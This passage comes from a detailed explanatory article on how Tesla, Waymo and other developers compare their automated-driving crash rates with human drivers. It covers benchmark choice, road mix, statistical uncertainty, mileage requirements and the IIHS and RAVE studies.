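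Some errors in the comparison work against Tesla, making human drivers look better or FSD look worse than they should. The federal figures leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone go unreported. The share must be smaller for crashes that set off airbags, but it isn't zero. The benchmark also counts miles driven by lorries and motorcycles, although a crash enters the database only if a passenger vehicle needed a tow. Tesla's count of major collisions may include some in which only a seat-belt tensioner fired. Nobody has worked out the combined size of these errors, so Benedetti's factor of three is approximate too.

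### Newer cars

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Newer cars of most brands have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, which prevent crashes whether or not the car can steer itself. Ten safety researchers told Reuters that this age difference skews Tesla's comparison.

Tesla's fleet gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Its early cars, which lack such features, had 189 major collisions in 161 million miles between January and October 2025, or one every 850,000 miles. Manually driven Teslas with the features averaged 1.97 million miles between major collisions, 2.3 times as far. The features may not account for the whole difference, because the owners and their journeys probably differ too.

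Benedetti's correction suggests that Tesla's early cars are a poor stand-in for the average vehicle on the road, although Tesla presents them as a good one. If the average American vehicle goes about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, the early cars crash more than twice as often as average, and comparing FSD with them exaggerates FSD's benefit. By the same estimate, newer Teslas driven manually crash at roughly the national average rate. That is surprising for young cars with many safety features, so something must offset those features, possibly the drivers, the places they drive or remaining differences in how crashes are counted.

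### The comparison Tesla prefers

Tesla has a good answer to many of these objections. It says the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison is with manually driven Teslas, and that the U.S. average merely reinforces the result. Both groups of Teslas use the same sensors and the same definition of a crash, which removes the tow-truck problem and reduces the age difference.

The advantage also shrinks. Koopman applied this comparison to the November 2025 motorway figures and got 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD and 5 million without, a ratio of 1.8. For all North American roads, IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) gives Tesla's July 2026 figures as 5.5 million miles with FSD and 2.2 million without, a ratio of 2.5. That month, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla put the advantage over manual driving at about twofold, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving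 Across 12B Miles*.

The European dashboard is detailed enough to show how much the safety comparison depends on the benchmark. The table uses the dashboard's North American data for January to October 2025, when cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer, had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles with FSD.

| Benchmark | Miles per major collision, benchmark | Miles per major collision, FSD | Ratio |
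|---|---|---|---|
| "U.S. average", November 2025 edition | 0.70 million | 5.0 million | 7.2 |
| The same, corrected by Benedetti's factor of three | About 2.1 million | 5.0 million | About 2.4 |
| Early Teslas without active safety features | 0.85 million | 5.0 million | 5.9 |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 1.97 million | 5.0 million | 2.5 |
| The same, adjusted to FSD's mix of roads | 2.5 million | 5.0 million | 2.0 |
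| The same, on motorways only | 4.7 million | 8.5 million | 1.8 |

If manually driven Teslas are the best comparison, as Tesla says, its headline figure should be about two or two and a half times fewer collisions. Tesla instead advertises a figure from a comparison it considers less direct. On its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla said that Teslas using FSD have fewer collisions than those driven without it, then promised "7x fewer major and minor collisions" in the next sentence. That figure compares Teslas using FSD with the U.S. average, but most readers would assume it compares the two groups of Teslas.

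### An advantage made by roads

Even the ratio of 2.5 is partly an illusion, because people use FSD more on motorways, where cars travel much further between crashes. Suppose that FSD has no effect on safety at all. With or without it, cars crash once per 6 million miles on motorways and once per 2 million miles elsewhere. If 64% of FSD's miles are on motorways, its crash rate per million miles is

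**0.64/6 + 0.36/2 = 0.287**

which is one crash every 3.5 million miles. If only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the rate is

**0.30/6 + 0.70/2 = 0.400**

which is one every 2.5 million. FSD appears to be 1.4 times as safe although it changes nothing.

In Tesla's data, 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles were on motorways, a smaller gap than in the example. But manually driven Teslas went 3.5 times as far between major collisions on motorways as on other roads, compared with three times in the example. Applying the manual crash rate for each type of road to the miles FSD drove there removes the effect of the different mix of roads. At those rates, manual drivers would have had about 753 major collisions over the same miles, compared with FSD's 382, which gives the ratio of 2.0 in the table. Using the manual drivers' mix of roads for both groups gives 1.9.

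Road mix probably also explains much of the safety advantage Tesla earlier claimed for Autopilot. In the last quarter of 2022, Tesla recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.40 million without, a ratio of 3.5. Drivers used Autopilot mainly on motorways. On the 2025 figures, a system that had no effect on crash risk and ran only on motorways would have looked 2.4 times as safe as manual driving on all roads.

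Tesla has lost some trust because of this history. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, said that FSD seemed on the surface to be performing "fairly well", but he had "very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions", according to The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. Such distrust is a good reason to check the figures, but it doesn't show how inaccurate they are.

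### What matching the roads leaves out

Chance can't explain the remaining factor of two. With 382 collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 2.2. If the ratio is misleading, the cause must be a systematic difference between the two groups of miles.

Tesla told European regulators that its fleet figures don't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, and warned readers to treat them "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". In its American safety report, however, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

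Drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Research that Reuters cites found that they often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, which is hard for people too, so manual driving gets more of the difficult miles. Suppose that on every type of road, bad conditions make a mile five times as dangerous. If bad conditions made up 5% of FSD's miles and 35% of manual miles, FSD would look twice as safe even if it had no effect on safety.

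Nobody has shown that such a big difference in conditions exists, but several smaller differences could together have the same effect. Three that each favored FSD by 26% would multiply to a factor of two. The drivers are one likely source. In late 2025, Tesla's total of 6.4 billion FSD miles averaged about 2,200 miles for each American car equipped for FSD, so most of those cars' driving was probably manual. Koopman suggests that the owners who pay for FSD may be older and live in richer areas with better roads.

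The cars being compared also differ. The dashboard compares FSD on Hardware 4 with manual driving in every Tesla that has active safety features, including much older cars. Tesla could have matched the cars more closely, as it did in a separate study of lane changes, where both groups drove Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD.

In the lane-change study, cars using FSD had eight minor collisions in 163 million motorway lane changes, while manual drivers had 528 in 106 million. FSD's collision rate was about a hundredth of the manual rate, a much larger difference than for motorway driving as a whole, where FSD's rate of minor collisions was about half the manual one. The difference in lane changes may be so large partly because people change lanes in tight spots where FSD would wait, which would make the manual lane changes in the study harder on average.

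Selection could also make FSD look worse than it is. Koopman mentions many anecdotes about drunk drivers relying on it. If tired or drunk people are especially likely to switch FSD on, some of the riskiest drivers on the road account for part of its mileage, and an unadjusted comparison would understate its benefit.

### Five seconds

The five-second rule also affects the comparison. Tesla says the window accounts for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take control. The window is fairer than counting only crashes in which FSD was still on at impact, but five seconds is short for an inattentive driver, and federal crash reporting uses 30. If FSD turned into the wrong lane and the driver took over but crashed seven seconds later, Tesla would record a crash in manual driving. That would improve FSD's record and worsen the manual-driving record it is compared with.

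Tesla hasn't published the number of crashes between five and 30 seconds after FSD switches off, so the size of this effect is unknown. To cancel the twofold advantage on matched roads, about 350 major collisions from the ten months would have to fall in that gap, nearly as many as the 382 that Tesla attributed to FSD. The five-second window alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage. A 30-second window would also be flawed, because it would count some crashes that drivers caused well after taking over as FSD crashes.

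### Crashes that never reach the database

Tesla's count depends on the car being able to report the crash. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the damage was so severe. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cite Tesla's acknowledgement that poor mobile coverage or damaged communication equipment can keep it from capturing some events (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

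The missing crashes make FSD look better in a comparison with the U.S. average, because that average is based on police reports, which don't depend on the car's equipment. Much of the effect should cancel out in a comparison with manually driven Teslas. If 5% of major collisions were missing from both groups, the ratio between them would stay the same, but it would change if FSD's crashes were more often violent enough to destroy the equipment.

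The published totals can't show whether a developer's own crash statistics are better evidence, because they count a major collision the same way whether it leaves the driver with a bruise or kills everyone in the car. Tesla says it gives no separate figure for deaths with FSD because the car's automatic reports don't record them. Koopman replies that Tesla must report known deaths to NHTSA, learns of others through lawsuits, and could take a sample from its own insurance business.

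Without a death rate for FSD, Tesla has little basis for saying that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. At the 2025 death rate, 3.3 trillion miles of driving leads to about 36,000 deaths, so FSD would have to prevent nearly nine in ten of them. According to Reuters, the estimate assumes that Teslas with FSD replace every American vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

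Tesla says it spent several months validating the 2025 collision figures with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator. They looked for duplicate crashes, compared the records with the cars' telemetry and verified whether FSD had been on. These checks make clerical errors less likely, but they can't find crashes that Tesla never learned of, and they don't correct for differences between the two groups' drivers, cars and conditions.

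### A dozen crashes in Europe

Tesla's European figures, unlike its American ones, rest on very few crashes. In July 2026 the company said that FSD was 5.2 times as safe as manual driving over about 65 million km in five countries. FSD had no major collisions in 41.9 million km on motorways and six in 23.8 million km elsewhere, IT之家 reports. Tesla claimed a factor of 8.5 for motorways alone, although a count of zero doesn't directly give a finite ratio. At the 2025 rate for manually driven European Teslas, about three major collisions would be expected over the same motorway distance, and the chance of having none would be about 5%.

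By September the distance had reached 102 million km and the overall factor had fallen to 4.1, according to EVWire. Webull reports three collisions on motorways and nine elsewhere for FSD, compared with 137 and 490 for manually driven Teslas. With only 12 FSD collisions, the 95% interval for the factor of 4.1 runs from about 2.3 to 7.9, even if the comparison has no other flaws. Chance could easily explain the fall from 5.2, so it isn't evidence that FSD got worse. Road mix probably inflates both factors too, because about 64% of FSD's European distance up to July was on motorways, compared with 45% for manually driven European Teslas in 2025.

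### Super Cruise and the insurers

Other carmakers also publish flattering statistics. Koopman cites a claim that General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, has had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. If a count of zero over that distance were complete, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the crash rate at one every 233 million miles. But Koopman notes that at-fault crashes are only some of all crashes. At the rate for manually driven Teslas on motorways, there would be about 150 major collisions in 700 million miles, regardless of fault. Even at half that rate, there would be about 75.

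The claim of zero therefore depends on who assigned the blame and how. At Level 2, a company could blame the driver for almost any crash caused by a software mistake that the driver didn't correct. Tesla's practice of counting crashes regardless of fault is much better.

Insurance data offer a partial check on developers' figures, since insurers lose money if they misjudge risk. According to Koopman, IIHS regards systems of this kind as convenience features and has not found that they improve safety, while insurance records for Teslas are unremarkable. These findings are a reason to doubt a sevenfold benefit, but they are less useful for judging a small one, because an insurer's loss figures for a model cover all of its driving, whether or not FSD is on. If FSD halved the crash rate in a tenth of a fleet's miles, total crashes would fall by only 5%, and differences in repair costs or drivers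 could easily hide that.

Tesla's insurance business offers customers lower premiums the more they drive with FSD on, as described in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*. If an independent insurer offered this discount, it would suggest that the insurer's claims data showed a lower risk. But Tesla also profits from selling FSD, so it might offer the discount to encourage people to use it. The discount would be good evidence if Tesla published the claims data behind it in enough detail to compare similar drivers.

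### What the flaws don't prove

Critics can misuse crash counts too. In November 2026 the newsletter Motorhead wrote that FSD had become less safe than human drivers. Its evidence included federal reports of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance and airbag deployment. From January to September, these reports rose 160% from the previous year to 536 on motorways, and 186% to 414 on other roads.

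Tesla's running total of FSD miles also nearly doubled in eight months, from 6.4 billion in November 2025 to about 12 billion the following July. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD's miles driven off motorways rose from 36% to 42% between the November 2025 and October 2026 editions. In the earlier example, that shift would reduce the distance between crashes by about 6% even if the software stayed the same.

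A rough check doesn't support the newsletter's headline. Tesla drivers averaged more than 20 million miles a day with FSD in early 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada. At that pace, they would drive about 5.5 billion miles in nine months, and 950 airbag crashes would mean one every 5.7 million miles. That is close to Tesla's own figure and far above the roughly 2 million miles per crash for manually driven Teslas and, after Benedetti's correction, for the average American vehicle.

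The check is crude, because some of those miles were outside the United States, some of the crashes may have involved Autopilot, and the reports may be incomplete. But the federal reports use the 30-second window and still give a rate similar to Tesla's, which is a further sign that the five-second rule doesn't exclude an enormous number of crashes.

Koopman thinks a fair comparison of driving with FSD on and off might well show that FSD is more dangerous, but adds, "Or not." Tesla's figures do make it less likely that FSD does a lot of harm. If supervised driving with FSD were twice as dangerous as manual driving on the same roads, the remaining biases would have to favor FSD by a factor of four to produce the ratio of 2.0. If FSD made no difference, a factor of two would be enough, which is quite plausible given the differences in drivers, cars and conditions. The figures can't show whether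 FSD helps, does nothing or does moderate harm.

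## What does a sound comparison with human drivers need?

A sound comparison needs enough driving to rule out luck, and a human benchmark that covers similar types of crashes, roads and cars. Tesla's FSD statistics cover billions of miles, but their benchmark is weak. Most developers of driverless cars, by contrast, haven't driven far enough for deaths or serious injuries to show a pattern.

### How many miles are enough?

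Kalra and Paddock start with the easiest case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash. The calculation is the one for clean test runs, with miles in place of runs. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death at the human rate, the distance *n* needed for 95% confidence follows from

***R*^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)**

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That makes *R* equal to 0.9999999891 and *n* about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives almost the same answer.

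NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November 2026, gives a lower human rate of 1.02 for the first half of the year, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles. Part of the increase is probably seasonal, since the 2025 rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year. The benchmark also depends on which deaths are counted. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, gives 1.12 for the same six months, which would lower the requirement to 267 million miles. The council includes deaths up to a year after a crash, whereas NHTSA stops at 30 days.

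Showing that a system is better than human drivers takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the system's true rate, the distance needed is

***n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²**

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test would require 11 billion miles of driving for a system with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. For a system with 5% fewer deaths, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time.

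Large improvements are easier to detect. Suppose that a system prevents 80% of deaths. Over 617 million miles at the 2026 rate, a fleet no better than human drivers would have two deaths or fewer only 5% of the time, while this system would do so 87% of the time. (With so few deaths, the formula above is unreliable, so these figures come directly from the Poisson model.)

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to cover such distances before a system went on sale. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, at a time when Google had 55 and had tested them for about 1.3 million miles. On its safety data page, Waymo now reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It covered most of that distance while carrying paying passengers, so the evidence came after deployment began.

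### Why less severe crashes give answers sooner

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet needs roughly a seventieth of the distance to record as many of them. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, with a column for deaths recalculated at the 2026 rate.

| Miles needed to | Deaths, 2013 rate | Deaths, 2026 rate | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
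| Match the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 294 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 9.4 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 12 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A system can reduce minor crashes without reducing deaths. For example, if human drivers have 1,000 minor crashes and one fatal crash, and a system has 100 minor crashes and two fatal ones over the same distance, the system has cut total crashes by about 90% but doubled fatal crashes.

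Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. An overall percentage therefore depends on the mix of crashes, which is different for fatal crashes than for minor ones. Fatal crashes often involve high speeds, and Waymo's published comparison leaves out motorways.

### Matching the crashes

Lin and colleagues point out that even when rates are calculated per mile, the validity of a comparison depends on the benchmark, the place and the operating conditions. It is also hard to count the same events for automated vehicles and human drivers.

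Driverless-car companies report many bumps that a human driver would ignore. In 41% of the Waymo crashes reported under the Standing General Order, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Researchers can apply the same threshold to human drivers and driverless cars, such as an airbag deployment. Towing is a poor threshold because a robotaxi may need a tow after a light knock that damages a sensor, whereas a person would have driven home.

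Another common mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the right benchmark is 3.3. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous if it were measured against 1.9.

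Even RAND's calculation has this problem, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They all work for Waymo, but their point is sound. RAND's benchmark counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record counts its vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If every 100 deaths corresponded to 140 vehicles in fatal crashes, RAND's requirement of 294 million miles would fall to 210 million.

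The human crash rate needs a correction for crashes that people don't report. If a share *u* of crashes never reaches the police, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by (1 − *u*). Waymo uses NHTSA's estimate of 32% for injury crashes, which multiplies the recorded rate by about 1.47. This estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ in Waymo's cities, so it is useful to calculate the result with and without the correction. With it, Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and its own rate of 0.67 is 82% lower. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. If the correction is too large, it somewhat overstates Waymo's advantage, but most of the advantage remains without it.

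### Matching the driving

The human benchmark can vary by a factor of three or more depending on where a system drives. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Even a citywide human crash rate can mislead, because crash rates vary by district. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of a driverless service in San Francisco. The service first ran in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove more in dense districts, where the human crash rate was more than 30% above that average. Waymo now divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drove there. This is the same method used to correct Tesla's figures for road type, applied to districts instead.

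A developer can also make its robotaxis look better by choosing a local benchmark with a high human crash rate. Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* criticises the study behind that benchmark, which had a "high confidence" crash rate for a small part of the city but used a different, higher rate for the whole city.

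Time of day is harder to match. People crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the hour because the public mileage data it uses for its benchmark are annual averages. Weather is less of a problem in its current results because none of the cities has much snow, but this also means the results can't show how safe its cars are in snow.

The age of the human-driven cars matters too, as Tesla's statistics showed. Researchers must also leave out supervised crashes when they calculate a crash rate for driverless miles. If the IIHS researchers had divided all 89 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes by its 50 million driverless miles, they would have found a reduction of 56% instead of 68%.

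### The RAVE checklist

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) include many of these precautions in *RAVE checklist*, which makes 15 recommendations for studies that look back at the crash records of automated vehicles. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

| Part | Recommendations, in brief |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | Match crashes and exposure; when in doubt, err against the system; prefer outcomes that can be measured directly; adjust data where this helps; quantify the uncertainty |
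| Transparency | Cite every data source; summarise both data sets; describe the vehicles and where they operated; document each step; state the limitations |
| Interpretation | Build on earlier research; ask a specific question; keep the conclusions within the study's scope; be careful when moving from minor to severe crashes; give crashes per mile |

When researchers follow the advice to err against the system, readers can treat the result as a minimum. In one Waymo study, for example, researchers didn't know whether the police had filed a report on some crashes, so they counted a crash as police-reported if police were investigating it or might have been.

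The last recommendation matters because Tesla reports miles per crash, which makes improvements hard to compare. Going from 1 million to 2 million miles per crash prevents one crash every 2 million miles, but the same-sized increase from 5 million to 6 million prevents one every 30 million miles.

The checklist also rejects questions as broad as "is this system safer than human drivers?" A study can answer a narrower question, such as whether a system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area. The checklist adds that supervised testing can't support claims about driving without a supervisor.

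Seven of the 15 authors worked for developers of automated vehicles, including the lead author, who works for Waymo. The others came from universities, insurers and research institutes, and included two of the IIHS researchers. The recommendations are mostly ordinary good practice and would catch errors for or against automated vehicles, so the developers' involvement is not a strong objection to them. However, a study can follow all of them and still be wrong if a company supplied incomplete data. An international standard based partly on the checklist is being prepared.

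### What IIHS found

The IIHS study of July 2026 is the most useful outside test so far. Its researchers removed hundreds of duplicates from the companies' federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They then discarded about a quarter of the remaining reports because the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road or no real crash had occurred, which left 736 crashes.

They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They said yes if an airbag had deployed, and no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes qualified: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies.

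Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and the rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower.

The study's most obvious weakness is that the researchers had to judge which crashes to count, but those judgements would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes. For Waymo's true count to be that high, the researchers must have wrongly rejected another 139 driverless Waymo crashes, nearly a quarter of the crashes they rejected across all companies. Some of the remaining bias probably makes Waymo look worse, because many human drivers don't report crashes even when they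 should, and Waymo's expensive sensors make it easier for a light impact to exceed the damage threshold.

The results varied widely by city.

| City | Waymo's police-reportable crash rate compared with human drivers (IIHS, 2021 to 2024) | Waymo's injury crash rate compared with its human benchmark (Waymo, to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
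| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

IIHS notes that its Austin sample was relatively small. Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024 and has since driven 21 million miles in the city. The early figure was a poor basis for saying that Waymo was either as dangerous as a human driver in Austin or safer.

The San Francisco results are harder to explain, because Waymo had already driven a lot there. The two columns measure crashes of different severity over different periods, and Waymo's benchmark is adjusted for unreported injuries and for the districts where its cars drive. Its cars may also be much better at preventing injuries than at preventing minor damage. But the gap between 35% and 90% is large enough that someone should recalculate both figures using the same crashes, years and benchmark. Until then, quoting only the 90% for San Francisco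 would be misleading.

### Waymo's own results

Waymo's latest results cover 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. They include all crashes in which another road user or object touched a moving or stopped Waymo, regardless of fault. The expected and actual crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals come from the Poisson model.

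| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's record but not for errors in the benchmark. Results for single cities can be much less certain. For example, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

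The method has been peer reviewed. In *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues derived the human crash rates from police records. Two further papers by Waymo researchers compared those rates with the company's crash record at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. All three papers appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Reviewers could judge the method and the reasoning, but they could not check whether Waymo had counted its miles correctly.

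Third-party liability insurance claims measure responsibility better than crash counts do, because people make them when they think another driver caused their loss. Waymo worked with Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, on two studies of these claims. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Waymo says it "completely eliminated" bodily injury claims, but that is too strong. By the rule of three, no claims in 3.8 million miles is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.8 per million miles.

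The second study covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer. These percentages imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Vehicle age therefore affects claims, but it explains little of Waymo's advantage.

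The Swiss Re studies are a useful check on the crash reports because Swiss Re has a commercial reason to measure risk accurately and the insurance claims come from people outside Waymo. The studies aren't fully independent, because Waymo staff co-wrote them and the claim rates also depend on Waymo's mileage figures.

### How far the results go

Nobody has yet shown that Waymo reduces deaths. At the 2026 national rate, human drivers would have had about 2.8 deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall slightly short of RAND's easiest test. For this reason, Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate. It points instead to a study in which its researchers simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the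 other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights will avoid starting many fatal crashes. Neither result covers crashes that only a robotaxi would cause.

Another reply is that RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that it is better to ask how much driving adds to earlier evidence. Suppose that testing has made engineers 90% sure that a system has a fifth of the human death rate, with a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 98% sure. If they had started at 50%, they would only reach 86%. The approach is sensible, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the earlier evidence, which outsiders often can't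 see.

Waymo's mileage is another possible weakness, because it comes from the company. Waymo publishes its miles by area and the federal report number of each crash, so other researchers can reproduce the calculation, but they can't confirm the mileage. The advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 48 million miles instead of the 271 million it claims, a gap far larger than an ordinary accounting error would produce. For a system that was only 10% better than human drivers, an 11% overstatement would be enough to erase the advantage, so checking the mileage matters far more for such a claim.

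Some critics object to the human benchmark because it includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure of 41% for the share of fatal crashes that involve alcohol. If drunk drivers also caused 41% of injury crashes, which is almost certainly too high, and drove hardly any miles, removing them would lower the expected number of injury crashes from 1,024 to about 604. Waymo's 183 would still be 70% lower. Both comparisons are reasonable. The one with all drivers shows what happens if robotaxis replace average driving, and the one with sober, attentive drivers tests whether robotaxis drive as well as people should.

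Robotaxis also drive some of their miles empty, when nobody inside can be hurt. This probably lowers Waymo's injury figures a little. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in crashes with airbag deployments was also 82%.

A more serious gap concerns crashes that a robotaxi causes without being touched, for instance by stopping suddenly and making two other cars collide. Waymo leaves these out because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. The comparison is still fair, but neither side's rate includes this kind of harm.

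Finally, the results come from particular places and from software that keeps changing. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, which gives the largest sample but makes the overall rate slow to reflect changes. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes during the last 10% of the miles, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.74 per million, and Waymo would still look 80% better than human drivers. A rolling rate for, say, the latest 50 million miles would reveal the problem much sooner. The results also exclude motorways and the newer cities among the 11 metropolitan areas Waymo now serves.

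### When the numbers mislead against a developer

Bad comparisons can make a system look worse than it is. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) recounts a 2018 study by Banerjee and colleagues, who claimed that automated vehicles were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. They compared 42 crashes from California, where test companies had to report damage of any amount, with national crash data. Scanlon and colleagues list the study among those that also confused crashes with crashed vehicles. That mistake accounts for a factor of only about 1.8. Much of the remaining difference may come from comparing crashes of any severity with crashes serious enough to involve the police.

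Electrek made a similar comparison for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. In February 2026, it counted 14 reported crashes since the service began in June 2025 and estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety report, the average American driver goes 229,000 miles between minor collisions, so Electrek concluded that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers.

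It was fair to hold Tesla to its own benchmark, but that benchmark leaves out gentle contact that the federal reports can include. If 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, that would be about three crashes in 800,000 miles. The rate would be 3.75 per million miles, slightly below the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study.

That doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis matched human drivers, because with only three crashes the 95% interval runs from about a fifth of the human rate to 2.7 times that rate. The 22% police-reportable share may also be too low, because NHTSA raised its damage threshold in 2025, which removed many trivial crashes from the reports. If seven of the 14 crashes were police-reportable, the rate would be about twice the human one, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.4 times.

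An important bias favored Tesla because an employee who could stop the car was aboard for almost all of those miles, so the crashes are those that supervision failed to prevent. The early Austin record was too small and too poorly matched to show whether the robotaxis were better or worse than human drivers, or how they would perform without supervision. It was still reason to examine individual crashes and to ask Tesla for its mileage.

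### The mileage table a developer should publish

Most of the adjustments in this section depend on data about where, when and how a fleet drove its miles. Scanlon and colleagues argue that developers should release this information whether or not a government requires it. A useful table would have one row for each combination of the details below, showing the miles driven and any crashes.

| Column | Detail needed | What it makes possible |
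|---|---|---|
| Who was driving | No human driver; trained safety driver; supervising customer; manual driving | Keeping driverless and supervised records apart |
| Place | Cells of about one square kilometre, or counties where traffic is light | A human benchmark from the same streets |
| Road | Motorway or other road, with the speed limit | Removing the effect of road mix |
| Time | Month, day of the week and block of hours | Comparing night with night, and spotting recent changes |
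| Conditions | Rain, snow, fog and darkness | Checking which conditions the record covers |
| Vehicle | Model, year, hardware and software version | Comparing similar cars and finding faulty releases |
| Occupants | With or without passengers | Estimating how much empty cars affect injury rates |
| Miles | Distance from the vehicle logs, excluding private land | A consistent denominator |
| Crashes | Federal report number and severity of each crash | Linking every crash to the miles it came from |

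Waymo already publishes much of this, including miles by small map cell and the report number of each crash, but it lists no download that breaks down the miles by software version or hour. Very fine detail could reveal individual passengers' trips, so a developer should merge cells and hours with little traffic, as long as the totals still add up.

The developer should also state its benchmarks, crash definitions and reporting periods before it sees the results. Otherwise it could try several combinations and publish the one that looks best. If it later corrects the mileage, it should keep the old version available and explain the change, because the correction alters every rate calculated from that mileage.

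Comparing driving with a driver-assistance system on and off requires data on the miles driven in each mode. comma.ai's totals give only the overall distance and the share driven by its software. Tesla separates motorways from other roads, but does not publish the times of day or the districts in which its customers use FSD.

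## What do crash-reporting rules capture and leave out?

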